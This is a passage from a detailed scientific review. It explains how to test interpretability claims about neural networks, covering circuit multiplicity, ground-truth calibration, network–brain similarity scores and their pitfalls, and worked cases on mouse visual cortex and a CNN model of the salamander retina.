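Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They added the connections found only in one word group's circuits to the connections common to all groups. Accuracy on the other groups improved 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on that group. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between groups also gave no sign of different computations.

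A method that never finds a difference would give the same result, so the study needed a positive control. The researchers trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. Ablation showed that six of these networks used different parts for copying and recall, and the same analysis detected the difference in all six.

Whether the 75 circuits conflict depends on how specific the claim is. They give incompatible lists of connections but describe the same copying algorithm. Similarly, in the network with two copies of X, "A carries the input" and "B carries the input" conflict if the claim is about a particular unit, but not if it is only that the network copies its input.

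The level of detail at which a circuit is tested also affects the result. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the selected connections with keeping every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one selected connection. The coarser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points because it kept a much larger circuit than the one reported. The equivalent mistake in a convolutional network is to report only the weights between particular channels but keep all the other weights of those channels during the test.

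Their conclusion is limited because they did not look for specialisation at particular positions in the sequence or among features within a component. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) applied a functional test to its own set of differing circuits and found that they were not interchangeable. Each set of surviving circuits therefore needs its own test, in which every circuit runs on the images used to find the others.

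### Calibrating the method on known networks

None of this shows how often the whole procedure reaches the wrong verdict. For that, the experimenter needs ground-truth networks, whose mechanism somebody knows because they built it. A calibration for the claim about channel 40 could run as follows:

1. A colleague builds a set of small convolutional networks. Some contain a channel that implements the energy model. The others contain a mimic, such as a sum of rectified filters, a channel that relays an energy computed earlier, or a detector for something that accompanies vertical stripes.
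2. The colleague adjusts the mimics until their tuning curves match the real channel's, then trains the rest of each network around the planted channel while keeping the planted weights fixed.
3. The experimenter receives the networks in random order, without labels, and applies the same tests and thresholds as in the real case.
4. The colleague reveals the labels and counts the mimics accepted and the real channels rejected, separately for each kind of mimic.

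If the experimenter rejects all ten mimics in a test, the true false-acceptance rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 5%, the experimenter must reject 59 mimics without an error. Planted circuits are also likely to be tidier than learned ones, so the error rate on a real network may well be higher.

Existing benchmarks use language and algorithmic tasks. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers so that their internal steps follow a specified algorithm and units outside the circuit that implements it cannot affect the output. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten of these networks and four tasks in ordinary language models to test a common method of scoring circuits. The method replaces everything outside the circuit and measures how closely the output matches the full network's.

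For each of the ten networks, Geng and colleagues compared the planted circuit with altered circuits of the same size. They counted an error whenever the score ranked one circuit above another that better reproduced the network's answers on new inputs. When they replaced activations in the rest of the network with activations from other inputs, the error rate ranged from 0% to 9.3%. It reached 15.6% with average activations and 77.2% with zeros. The comparison somewhat favours activations from other inputs, because Geng and colleagues also used that replacement to decide which circuit was better. Even so, the range of error rates with zeros is a good reason to calibrate the exact intervention a study will use.

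None of these 14 tasks concerns vision, but two studies come closer. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, read complete mechanisms from the weights of several small trained networks, one of which performs a one-dimensional version of a vision task. Such a network could serve as ground truth, though the account of its mechanism is itself an interpretation. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) works with textures. Its networks start from weights that implement a known algorithm, and constraints during training keep them related to it. For now, measuring error rates for claims about curve detectors or motion units requires building the test networks first.

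### What to report when several explanations survive

If the purpose is only to predict or control the unit, having several explanations that fit equally well may not be a problem. Méloux and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view and draw a comparison with classical mechanics, which has two formulations that use different basic quantities but give identical predictions. The pragmatic view doesn't help someone who wants to compare the unit with a neuron.

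In that case, the experimenter should claim only what the remaining explanations have in common. If A and B both remained possible, the experimenter could still report that the output is |a − b| and that one hidden unit computes ReLU(a − b). Circuits that prove interchangeable at the stated level of detail can count as one explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. Researchers who model the fly's motion pathway similarly report an ensemble of networks instead of a single one.

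The report should also say how wide the search was, since an experimenter who tried only one alternative will have few survivors. If an affordable experiment could separate those that remain, it should name the experiment and estimate the number of trials. For the imaginary channel 40, the result might read:

Within the stated range, the response of channel 40 matches the energy model to within 5%. Sixteen listed units in layer 2 are enough to produce this response, but no test has shown that fewer would fail. Ten repeated searches on new photographs all found the same eleven of these units. The other five can be assigned to A² and B² in two ways that fit all the swaps. The two assignments predict different responses when units 12 and 31 are driven together, and telling them apart should take at least 200 pairs of images. In a blind calibration on 60 mimics, the same procedure accepted two,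 both relays.

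## Comparing a network's responses with the brain's

Extending the claim about channel 40 to complex cells in an animal would require comparing the network with a brain. A typical experiment samples only a small share of the brain's neurons and leaves most of the wiring unknown, so researchers usually compare a whole layer's responses with those of a whole brain area and summarize the result in one score.

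### Three scores and what they ignore

Linear prediction fits a weighted sum of a layer's units to each neuron's responses to some images, then measures how well that sum predicts the neuron's responses to other images. It doesn't test how the units compute their responses or whether the layer contains anything that the neurons lack.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how much a system's activity differs between every pair of images, does the same for a second system, and correlates the two lists of differences. It does not identify which image properties cause the differences.

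Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how strongly the units of one system vary together with those of the other. Let X and Y hold the two systems' activations, with one row per image and each unit's average subtracted. The score is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. Rotating either activation space leaves the score unchanged, so CKA does not depend on which unit carries which signal.

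Networks A and B show how these omissions can hide a difference between algorithms. A's hidden units hold p = ReLU(a − b) and q = ReLU(b − a), while B's hidden parts hold p and b − a. Because b − a = q − p, weighted sums of A's units predict both of B's parts exactly, so linear prediction gives a perfect score even though the two algorithms differ. On the inputs (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), the CKA between A and B is about 0.96.

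*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) warns that the measures RSA, CKA and linear prediction can lead to different conclusions about which systems are alike. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) found that measures separate families of networks better when they allow less freedom in matching one system to the other. A measure that pairs single units would separate A from B, because B's signed difference can be negative, while neither of A's units can.

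Low scores can mislead too. Liu (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, considers systems that encode more features than they have units. All three measures then depend on how the units encode the features as well as on which features they encode, so two networks with identical features can score lower than two that share only some.

### Testing the scores on known networks

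Brain-Score is a public benchmark that compares networks with recordings from primates. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) found that networks of very different designs scored almost the same on it. In three of the four visual areas, the standard deviation between networks was below 0.03. Either these networks are about equally good models of the brain, or the score doesn't capture the differences between them.

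To find out, they used a known network in place of the brain and compared how well candidate networks matched 3,000 units from each of its layers. The networks came from six designs, including three convolutional networks, a vision transformer and CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that feed its activity back into itself. The conditions were ideal because there was no noise and the candidates always included a network of the same design as the known network, usually trained from a different random start.

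With linear prediction, the right design scored highest for most layers, but a wrong design scored higher for several layers of three of the networks. When the target was ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the best match was sometimes CORnet-S, which does. A researcher who trusted the score would have wrongly concluded that the network standing in for the brain was recurrent. Han and colleagues point to an earlier study in which researchers argued for recurrent connections in the primate visual system partly on such grounds. With CKA, the right design scored highest every time, though sometimes by a small margin.

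A real brain's design will not be among the candidates, so a more realistic question is whether the scores identify the right general type. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, excluding each target's own design from the candidates. In most layers the two types had significantly different average scores, but the scores of individual networks overlapped so much that the answer could depend on which networks a researcher tried.

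The right design was easier to distinguish from the others with pictures of objects or ordinary photographs than with textures and noise, even in early layers. Brain-Score uses those texture and noise images for the early visual areas V1 and V2. That set had only 135 images, while each of the others had at least 3,000, so the number of images may explain some of the difference.

AlexNet predicts the brain's responses about as well as it predicts those of another AlexNet, so even a network that shared the brain's design could hardly score better on this measure.

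The score can also change while the network's output stays the same. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes adjusting trained weights to raise or lower the score for inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late visual area important for recognising objects, while holding the outputs fixed. In one network the score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, a wider range than the 0.075 between the best and worst trained models. A small lead on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence for the leading network's design.

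Networks can also get the same similarity score while differing internally. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and used an extra training objective to change how the units were organised. RSA and CKA scores stayed statistically the same, but the networks differed in their weight patterns and in how well they handled unfamiliar images. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) reports that trained and random networks sometimes predict the responses of human visual cortex equally well while capturing different parts of those responses.

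### Confounded stimuli

A correlated detector can get a high RSA score if the stimuli are badly chosen. For example, if the first pixel stays at 3 while the second, b, rises from 0 to 3, the contrast, 3 − b, falls while the output of network C, the plain sum 3 + b, rises. Yet any two of these images differ by the same amount in contrast as in C's output, so RSA gives a correlation of 1. If the images are instead (3, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 0), the pairwise differences are 3, 3 and 0 in contrast but 3, 3 and 6 in C's output, and the correlation is −1.

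Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues produced the same effects in full-sized networks in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022). They trained a network on small photographs in ten categories, each marked with a single pixel whose position indicated the category. They placed the pixels so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between categories in a normally trained network. The network relied on the pixel, and its accuracy fell to near chance without it. Yet on marked images, the RSA score between this network and the normal one was about as high as between two normal networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the normal network's category distances.

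Recordings from macaque IT gave a similar result. The monkeys had seen the pictures without patches, but networks that relied on a small patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unmarked pictures.

The researchers ran another experiment because one could object that they had worked backwards from the answer to create a confound that no ordinary collection of photographs would contain. This time they placed the pixels by category alone, putting living things near one another, faces near other faces, and so on. The resulting network matched human IT as well as a normally trained one did, while random positions gave a significantly lower score.

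Real image properties may well follow the same hierarchy. Cats and dogs, for example, resemble each other in colour and texture as well as in shape. This makes the problem plausible, but Dujmović and colleagues do not show that it explains any particular published score. They still recommend RSA for testing whether recordings show the differences that a stated hypothesis predicts. To test a claim about contrast, an experimenter would work out the differences predicted by contrast and by total brightness, then choose images for which the two predictions disagree.

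### Images that a network treats as identical

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested which differences between images have little effect on a network's responses. They recorded a network's activations for a natural image at one stage, then altered a noise image step by step until it produced nearly the same activations. They call the altered image a model metamer. In a feedforward network, every later stage then responds in nearly the same way to both images. If the differences that don't affect the network's responses also don't affect how people categorize images, people should put the metamer in the same category as the original.

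People sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They generally recognised metamers from the early stages of ten standard vision networks but did little better than guessing with those from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. Three of these networks ranked first, second and fourth on a neural prediction benchmark when the experiments began. Across 26 networks, Brain-Score results did not significantly predict how recognisable the metamers were.

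Metamers from networks trained without category labels were still hard for people to recognise. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to make the network misclassify them, made the metamers easier to recognise, though still harder than natural images. When people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually misclassified them too. Many of the image changes that don't affect a network's responses therefore seem peculiar to that network, which is a reason to look for a brain-like unit in several networks before comparing it with a neuron.

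Feather and colleagues note that a network that copied its input would pass the test, because its metamers would look like the originals. If a network fails, its representation can't account for human recognition by itself, although the brain may contain that representation among others.

### How alike is alike enough

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes using other brains as the standard for a good score. The experimenter uses a chosen measure to compare every pair of animals, then uses the same measure to compare the network with each animal. The network passes if the two sets of results do not differ significantly and the network is not systematically further from the animals than they are from one another. A model of a whole organism must also match the organism's behaviour.

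A network that passed the test would, by that measure, resemble an animal as closely as another animal does. Researchers could also use the test to decide when to stop trying to raise a score. On a standard set of macaque IT recordings, current networks reach about 90% of the similarity between animals, so further gains on that set would mean little.

With few animals, however, the statistical part of the test is too easy to pass. If there are two animals and the measure is symmetric, there is one comparison between the animals and two between the network and an animal. A one-sided permutation test on these three values can't produce a p-value below 1/3, so no network could fail it. Feather, Khosla and colleagues accept that limited data can make the test too lenient, and recommend collecting more.

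They also say that such measures capture similarity at Marr's level of algorithms. That is too strong for linear prediction, which gives A and B a perfect score. Using the strictest measure that suits the question, as they advise, partly fixes this. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) suggests another partial remedy, comparing the pattern of scores across several brain regions.

Prediction is still useful. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), which describes a competition to predict brain responses to films, acknowledges that a better prediction is not necessarily a better explanation, but gives three reasons to seek better predictions. An adequate explanation should predict successfully, so failed predictions can rule theories out. Comparing successful models can suggest why they succeed. And researchers can easily run thousands of trial experiments on a good model in place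 of the brain, then check the findings in the living animal.

### Two-part receptive fields in the mouse

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) used a network as this kind of stand-in. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while imaging thousands of neurons in V1, then trained convolutional networks overnight to predict each neuron's responses. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses to new images was 0.71 after correction for noise.

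For each neuron, they synthesised the image with the strongest predicted response. They then synthesised 20 images that were as different from one another as possible, each with a predicted response at least 85% as strong. The neuron tolerates whatever differs between these images. In tests on simulated cells, the 20 images differed in phase for complex cells but not for simple ones, as expected.

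Many real neurons fitted neither description. For these neurons, the varied images all contained the same pattern in one part of the receptive field and what looked like different crops of a single texture in the other. Ding and colleagues tested this by building two-part stimuli, which combined the fixed part of a neuron's best image with random crops of a texture optimised for that neuron. For comparison, they built stimuli in which a texture filled the whole receptive field. They showed both kinds to the same neurons in live mice.

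| Stimulus | Average response in live mice |
|---|---|
| Varied images | 75% of the response to the best image |
| Two-part stimuli | 86% of the response to the varied images |
| Full textures | 31% of the response to the varied images |
| Natural patches closer to the best image | 63% of the response to the varied images |
| Random changes to the best image, also closer to it | 55% of the response to the varied images |

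The last two rows are controls for whether any image near the best one would work. Two-part stimuli reached 86% of the response to the varied images, but only about 65% of the response to the best image.

Both parts of the receptive field contributed to the response. Blanking the texture part of the best image cut the response to 33%, and blanking the fixed part cut it to 74%. In the two-part stimuli, swapping in a texture optimised for another neuron reduced the response to 74%, and replacing the fixed part with random natural patches reduced it to 55%. Ding and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations: eye movements and the usual arrangement of a centre and an opposing surround. Electrode recordings gave similar results to imaging.

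In 77% of neurons, the texture part preferred higher spatial frequencies than the fixed part, and about 5% showed the reverse. A typical two-part cell therefore responds to almost any crop of a fine texture on one side but requires a particular coarse pattern on the other. The researchers also filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with gratings and used the network to predict which pictures each neuron would prefer. The predicted favorite contained a boundary for 99% of neurons. The effect of frequency was weak in ordinary photographs, where the median correlation with the predicted response was 0.09 for frequency in the texture part and −0.14 for the fixed part.

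### The same response from different circuits

Ding and colleagues link the mouse cells to InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors, and suggest that brains and artificial networks may share this way of finding boundaries. Both the cells and the detectors prefer fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, and both seem to respond more to frequency than to objects. InceptionV1's detectors fire even where there is no edge between objects. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows this with the brushed metal and shiny screen of a music player. In the mouse, the texture part of the receptive field tended to line up with the high-frequency region, whether that region was a bird or the background.

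The match is less clear on the coarse side. The low-frequency signal in InceptionV1 hardly depends on orientation, so many coarse patterns should activate the detectors, whereas the mouse cells respond best to a specific one. Synthesising varied images for the detectors would show whether they also have a fixed part.

Even if a unit in InceptionV1 and a cell in the mouse brain responded alike, their circuits could differ. Let H₁ and H₂ be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right, and L₁ and L₂ the amounts of coarse texture. A simplified version of InceptionV1's circuit is ReLU(H₁ − 0.4H₂ + L₂ − 0.4L₁), in which some textures excite the unit and others inhibit it. A mouse cell might instead compute ReLU(H₁ + S₂ − 0.6), where S₂ is the response of a simple cell to one coarse pattern on the right. This circuit sums its inputs and applies a threshold, but texture never inhibits it.

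| Stimulus | Opposing circuit | Summing circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine texture left, preferred coarse pattern right | 2.0 (100%) | 1.4 (100%) |
| Fine texture on both sides | 0.6 (30%) | 0.4 (29%) |
| Preferred stimulus with fine texture added on the right | 1.6 (80%) | 1.4 (100%) |

Both circuits come close to the 31% that Ding and colleagues measured for full textures. Adding fine texture to the coarse pattern would distinguish them, provided that the addition does not change the simple cell's response. A drop in the response would still not establish that the mouse uses the opposing circuit, because divisive normalisation could also cause it.

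The study includes some evidence about wiring, from a dataset that combines recordings with electron-microscope reconstructions of the same neurons' connections. Ding and colleagues scored each neuron by how varied its 20 images were, then compared 706 connected pairs with nearby pairs that had no synapse between them. The receiving neuron's score exceeded the sending neuron's by 0.16 on average in connected pairs and by 0.14 in the others. This small difference fits the idea that cells build up tolerance by combining less tolerant inputs. But the analysis included only excitatory neurons, so it could not have detected the inhibitory half of an opposing circuit.

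Reading the weights of the network that predicts the mouse's responses would not reveal which circuit the mouse uses either, because the network's training rewarded only accurate predictions. To find out, an experimenter would have to record from or silence the cells that feed a two-part cell, including the inhibitory ones, and compare the results with each circuit's intermediate quantities. Physiologists can do this in the retina.

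## Worked case: a network trained to predict the retina's output

In the retina, photoreceptors turn light into electrical signals, and bipolar cells pass those signals to ganglion cells, which send the result to the brain. Amacrine cells, most of which are inhibitory, act on the bipolar and ganglion cells. ON cells respond when the light gets brighter, and OFF cells respond when it gets darker. Physiologists can record from all these cells and block some of the connections with drugs, so they can test whether a network works the way the retina does.

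*From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues, 2019) examines a network that predicts the firing of salamander ganglion cells almost as accurately as the cells' variability allows. A network can predict the firing accurately without working the way the retina does, so Tanaka and colleagues asked whether the retina goes through the same intermediate steps.

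### The network and four responses it reproduces

The network takes in a film of 50 × 50 pixels that covers the last 400 milliseconds in 40 time steps. Its first layer has eight channels, each of which applies one filter at 36 × 36 positions. Each filter covers 15 × 15 pixels and all 40 time steps. The second layer, also with eight channels, combines these signals across space only. The third layer has one output unit for each ganglion cell, which predicts that cell's firing rate. All three layers use rectification.

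To collect the training data, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, showed salamander retinas 50 minutes of photographs. The photographs changed every second and jittered as images do when the eye makes its small involuntary movements. The film contained no moving objects and no regular flashes, yet the trained network reproduced four responses that physiologists had discovered with such stimuli:

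- **Omitted flash:** when a regular series of dark flashes stops, many ganglion cells fire a large burst timed to the flash that never came. *Sophisticated temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells* reports that individual salamander cells tracked the period of the flashes in steps as small as 5 milliseconds.
- **Latency coding:** a stronger stimulus makes the cell fire earlier.
- **Motion reversal:** when a moving bar turns back, nearby cells fire a burst at a fixed delay after the turn. *A Public Confession* (2007) describes this burst as the result of a failed prediction of where the bar would go.
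- **Motion anticipation:** the peak of activity across the ganglion cells is further forward than the retina's processing delays would lead one to expect, which compensates for them.

Networks trained on white noise (randomly flickering checks) did not reproduce the omitted-flash burst and showed much weaker latency coding. Networks trained on natural photographs lacked the response to objects that move differently from their background, which appeared only in networks trained on films of swimming fish.

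### Reducing the network to a few units

Tanaka and colleagues reduced the network separately for each stimulus. They began with integrated gradients, the measure of contribution that Melander and colleagues later applied to ResNet-50. Let F(s) be the firing rate for a stimulus s, and assume that a uniform grey screen gives a rate of zero. Let zᵢ be the output of unit i's filter in the first layer, before the unit adds its constant and rectifies. The stimulus fades in from grey as αs, with α rising from 0 to 1, and the method averages the gradient along the way:

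F(s) = Σᵢ zᵢGᵢ, where Gᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂zᵢ at αs) dα

The product zᵢGᵢ is the unit's contribution, and Gᵢ is its effective weight. For example, if F = ReLU(z − 1) and z = 3, the response is 2. The gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so G is 2/3 and the contribution is 3 × 2/3 = 2. Using only the gradient at the grey screen would give a contribution of 0, and using only the gradient at the full stimulus would give 3.

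Other methods also divide a response into contributions that add up to it. If a response is the product of two inputs that both equal 1, raising them together from 0 credits each with half the response, but raising one fully before the other gives all the credit to the one raised last.

The first layer has 8 channels of 36 × 36 units, which gives 10,368 contributions at each moment. Contributions from units with the same output can be combined by adding their effective weights, without changing the total. When the whole screen flashes, all the units in a channel have the same output, so 8 contributions remain. When a long bar moves sideways, the units in each column of a channel have the same output, so 8 × 36 = 288 remain.

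Finally, Tanaka and colleagues kept the smallest set of channels that still showed the defining feature of the response, and connected them directly to the output with their effective weights. These weights change with the stimulus and can only come from the full network, so a circuit reduced this way leaves out whatever makes them change.

### The reduced circuits

For latency coding, an OFF channel excites the ganglion cell soon after the light dims, and a slower ON channel inhibits it. A larger change in light increases the inhibition, which cancels the later part of the excitation and makes the response peak earlier. Suppose a weak stimulus produces excitation of 2, 4, 5 and 3 in successive time steps, and inhibition of 1 in the last step only. The response is 2, 4, 5 and 2, which peaks in the third step. If a stronger stimulus produces excitation of 4, 8, 10 and 6 and inhibition of 0,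 0, 4 and 6, the response is 4, 8, 6 and 0, which peaks one step earlier.

Physiologists had already proposed a fast OFF pathway and a slow ON pathway, and Tanaka and colleagues cite drug experiments in which latency coding needed both. Maheswaranathan and colleagues later read those experiments differently, pointing out that the OFF pathway still showed latency coding when the ON pathway was blocked. In their own analysis of the network, delayed inhibition arose within both pathways. This fits the experiments better, but it also means that the 2019 circuit matched an incomplete biological account.

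Motion anticipation also depends on inhibition that cuts off excitation. A moving bar starts to excite a ganglion cell before it reaches the centre of the cell's receptive field. One channel carries this excitation, and another inhibits the cell more strongly on the trailing side, so the peak of activity shifts towards the bar's leading edge. Earlier theories used inhibition in much the same way but assumed that it arrives late. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that excitation and inhibition in the network largely overlap in time and differ in how lopsided they are.

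In motion reversal, a fixed weighted sum of the first layer's signals can't produce the burst, because signals from different positions cancel. In the network, one channel's effective weights rapidly change sign around the time of the burst, so the signals no longer cancel. For example, signals of 2 and −2 with equal weights of 1 add up to 0, but if the second weight becomes −1, they add up to 4. Another channel inhibits the cell more strongly when the bar turns further from the receptive field's centre. This cuts off the late part of the excitation and keeps the delay fixed.

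Tanaka and colleagues note that their reduced circuit agrees qualitatively with a 2014 model, based on experiments, in which ON and OFF bipolar cells are both crucial. But the burst is produced by a change of sign that the reduced circuit takes from the full network. Rectification in the later layers causes that change, so an explanation of the burst would have to include those layers.

An OFF channel produces the small responses during the series of flashes, and two ON channels produce the burst when a flash is omitted. One ON channel has a filter with an early peak and a long tail, so it adds up several recent flashes and contributes more when they come quickly. The other has a late peak and a short tail, so it responds only to the last flash and contributes the same amount at every rate. If the early contribution has size 2 and is centred on 100 milliseconds, and the late one has size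 1 and is centred on 200, the burst is centred on 133 milliseconds. When slower flashes reduce the early contribution to 0.5, the centre moves to 167 milliseconds.

Drug experiments had already suggested that the burst requires ON bipolar cells, but its timing had no good explanation. *An oscillatory circuit underlying the detection of disruptions in temporally-periodic patterns* proposed that these cells resonate at roughly the rate of the flashes, but later recordings from bipolar cells did not show this resonance. Another model, with one ON and one OFF pathway, shifted the start of the burst but not its peak. The three-channel circuit was therefore a new hypothesis, while the other three circuits mostly agreed with existing hypotheses.

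Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe the omitted-flash circuit as two OFF channels and one ON channel with a biphasic filter, so the ON channel's response to a flash swings one way and then the other. They also built a separate model with only three pathways and fixed weights, and it reproduced the main features of the response. This removes the problem of borrowed weights, at least for the omitted flash.

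The change from two ON channels to one could mean that different trained networks use different circuits, or it may only reflect a difference in how the channels were labeled. Tanaka and colleagues called a channel ON or OFF based on both its filter and its effective weight, so an OFF filter with a negative weight counted as ON. Maheswaranathan and colleagues, in their analysis of latency coding, used the filter alone. The difference matters to a physiologist because a retina would need an inhibitory cell to turn an OFF signal into an ON effect.

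### Testing the omitted-flash circuit

Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells*, tested the role of inhibition in mice. They presented series of 12 dark flashes to isolated retinas, at rates from 6 to 16 flashes per second, and measured the delay from the last flash to the peak of the burst of firing that followed. If the burst is timed to the missing flash, the delay should increase by as much as the period between flashes does, so the slope of delay against period should be 1. Of 143 ON cells that fired after the series ended, 40 had a slope of at least 0.7.

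The team then applied strychnine, which blocks glycine, the transmitter that some amacrine cells use to inhibit other cells. In the 12 cells tested, the burst remained but the average slope fell from 1.13 to 0.07, so the cells fired at about the same time after the last flash whatever the flash rate.

Choosing cells for their steep slopes would make the average slope fall somewhat on a second measurement even without a drug, but that doesn't seem to explain a fall to nearly zero. In another experiment, with 20 cells, Ebert and colleagues brightened the intervals between flashes, and the average slope fell only from 0.89 to 0.74.

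Their explanation is a synapse that weakens with use. In their model, ON excitation followed by slightly slower ON inhibition produces the burst. An OFF amacrine cell, which responds to the dark flashes, adds inhibition that delays it. Let n be the share of this cell's transmitter that is ready for release, k the rate at which the store refills, and r the rate at which activity uses it up. Then

dn/dt = k(1 − n) − rn,

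and n settles at k/(k + r). With k at 10 per second, as in the model, r = 1.1 gives n = 0.9 and r = 4.3 gives n = 0.7. Fast flashes reduce the inhibition by about 30% and slow ones by about 10%, so the burst comes sooner after fast flashes.

The circuit in Tanaka and colleagues' network and Ebert and colleagues' model both shift the burst by making one component depend on the flash rate. As the rate rises, early excitation grows in the circuit, while the inhibition that delays the burst shrinks in the model. The two therefore predict much the same timing until someone blocks the inhibition. Ebert and colleagues conclude that a purely excitatory mechanism does not fit their results, and suggest that the network's channels mix the properties of bipolar and amacrine cells.

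The network's mechanism may not be purely excitatory. A first-layer channel's contribution includes every route to the output, so a positive contribution can come from switching off an inhibitory unit in the second layer. An experimenter could imitate the effect of strychnine by silencing the second-layer channels that inhibit the output, then measuring the slope again. If the slope dropped to zero and the burst remained, the network's mechanism would be more like the mouse retina's than its reduced circuit suggests.

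The network's memory would still be too short. Ebert and colleagues' model predicted that after 5 flashes, too few for the synapse to settle, the slope would fall from about 1.1 to about 0.65. In recordings from one mouse, it fell from 0.84 to 0.69, and the burst was smaller at every rate except the slowest. At 16 flashes per second, the earliest bursts peaked 142 milliseconds after the last flash, so a 400-millisecond memory reaches back only to the fifth-last flash. At slower rates it covers fewer flashes. A network with that memory must therefore respond identically to 5 flashes and to 12 when bursts have these delays.

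The evidence for the weakening synapse is less direct than the evidence for inhibition. Ebert and colleagues set the synapse's parameters by hand to give a slope of 1, so the model's match at 12 flashes doesn't test the weakening. No drug removes the weakening without also changing the strength of the inhibition. A version of the model in which bipolar cells' synapses weaken also shifted the burst, although the team argue that it doesn't readily explain the effect of strychnine. According to *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*, a review of amacrine cells, nobody has identified the cells involved.

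Earlier work, mostly on salamanders, found that blocking amacrine cells did not abolish the burst, but it did not measure whether the burst still shifted with the flash rate. The mouse results support the network's explanation that an ON signal rebounds after the flashes, but contradict its explanation of the burst's timing in mice. They do not show whether the timing works differently in salamanders.

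### Hidden units and recorded interneurons

If the network uses the retina's intermediate steps, its hidden units should respond like bipolar and amacrine cells. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had recordings from 43 such cells in other retinas: 7 bipolar cells, 26 amacrine cells and 10 that could have been either. They gave the network the white noise used in those recordings and, for each cell, searched the 16 hidden channels at the cell's location for the response that best matched the cell's own.

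The best of the network's 16 channels correlated with a recorded cell about as well as the most similar other recorded cell did. Networks trained from different random starts gave similar results. Picking the best channel raises the correlation, but the comparison between cells also uses the best match, so selection doesn't account for the result. Since nobody had fitted the network to these cells, this is good evidence that it contains signals like theirs.

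Most of the recorded cells were OFF cells, so the comparison provides the least evidence about the ON channels, which the omitted-flash burst depends on. It also covers only what drives a unit, not how the unit affects the ganglion cell. In the network, one unit can excite some targets and inhibit others, while most retinal cells do only one or the other. Bipolar cells also connect directly to ganglion cells, but every signal in the network passes through the second layer, so some units there may be relays. Some amacrine cells even matched units in the first layer, which corresponds most naturally to bipolar cells.

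Other researchers have since used such networks to generate further hypotheses. Melander and colleagues applied contribution decomposition to retinal networks and found that the visual feature driving a ganglion cell changed with the combination of active hidden-unit groups. *Classification and analysis of retinal interneurons by computational structure under natural scenes* sorts mouse amacrine cells by the model units that drive them. *Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina* (Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues, 2024) compares models of primate ganglion cells on white noise and natural films.

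### When the light level changes

Photoreceptors adapt, becoming less sensitive and faster as the light gets brighter. A convolutional network with fixed filters has no such step. Idrees, Manookin and colleagues (2024), in *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms*, tested whether it needs one by putting a model of the photoreceptor's chemistry, with six differential equations, in front of a network similar to the salamander one. The scores are the median share of the explainable variation in ganglion cells' responses that each network predicted:

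| Test | Without photoreceptor layer | With photoreceptor layer |
|---|---|---|
| New natural film (primate) | 68% | 81% |
| Dim light, after training at two brighter levels (primate) | 24% | 54% |
| Very dim light, after training in bright light (rat) | −52% | 54% |

A negative score means the predictions were worse than always guessing the cell's average rate. When the test light level was between the two training levels, the networks did about equally well, so the missing photoreceptor layer mattered mainly outside the training range. Real ganglion cells respond more slowly in dimmer light, and so did the network with the photoreceptor layer. The network without it responded equally fast at both of its training levels.

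Extra parameters don't explain the improvement, since the network without the photoreceptor layer had more of them. Replacing the layer with a linear filter, which can't adapt, gave 73% on the natural film, not significantly better than having no layer. The result for rats needs more caution because the layer did not adjust itself from bright to very dim light. Idrees and colleagues replaced its parameters with ones they had fitted to another rat's retina in very dim light, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

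A network without the layer therefore mimics adaptation over the light levels in its training data. A network with the layer has the steps of adaptation because its designers built them in, as with the lines and early curves in the hand-built curve circuit. The most realistic version of this network did not predict best. It scored 75% on the natural film when its parameters were fixed at values measured in real rods, the photoreceptors used in dim light, and 81% when training could change them.

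### Verdicts

For latency coding, motion reversal and motion anticipation, the network's circuit resembles explanations that physiologists already held. But comparing two models doesn't measure the retina itself, and the older explanation of latency coding had to be revised. All the conclusions are about pathways, because the evidence doesn't match individual units to individual cells.

| Response | Verdict | Experiment that could change it |
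|---|---|---|
| Omitted flash: the burst | Implemented, if the claim is only that a biphasic ON signal rebounds after the dark flashes | Record ON bipolar cells during the series and compare them with the network's ON channels |
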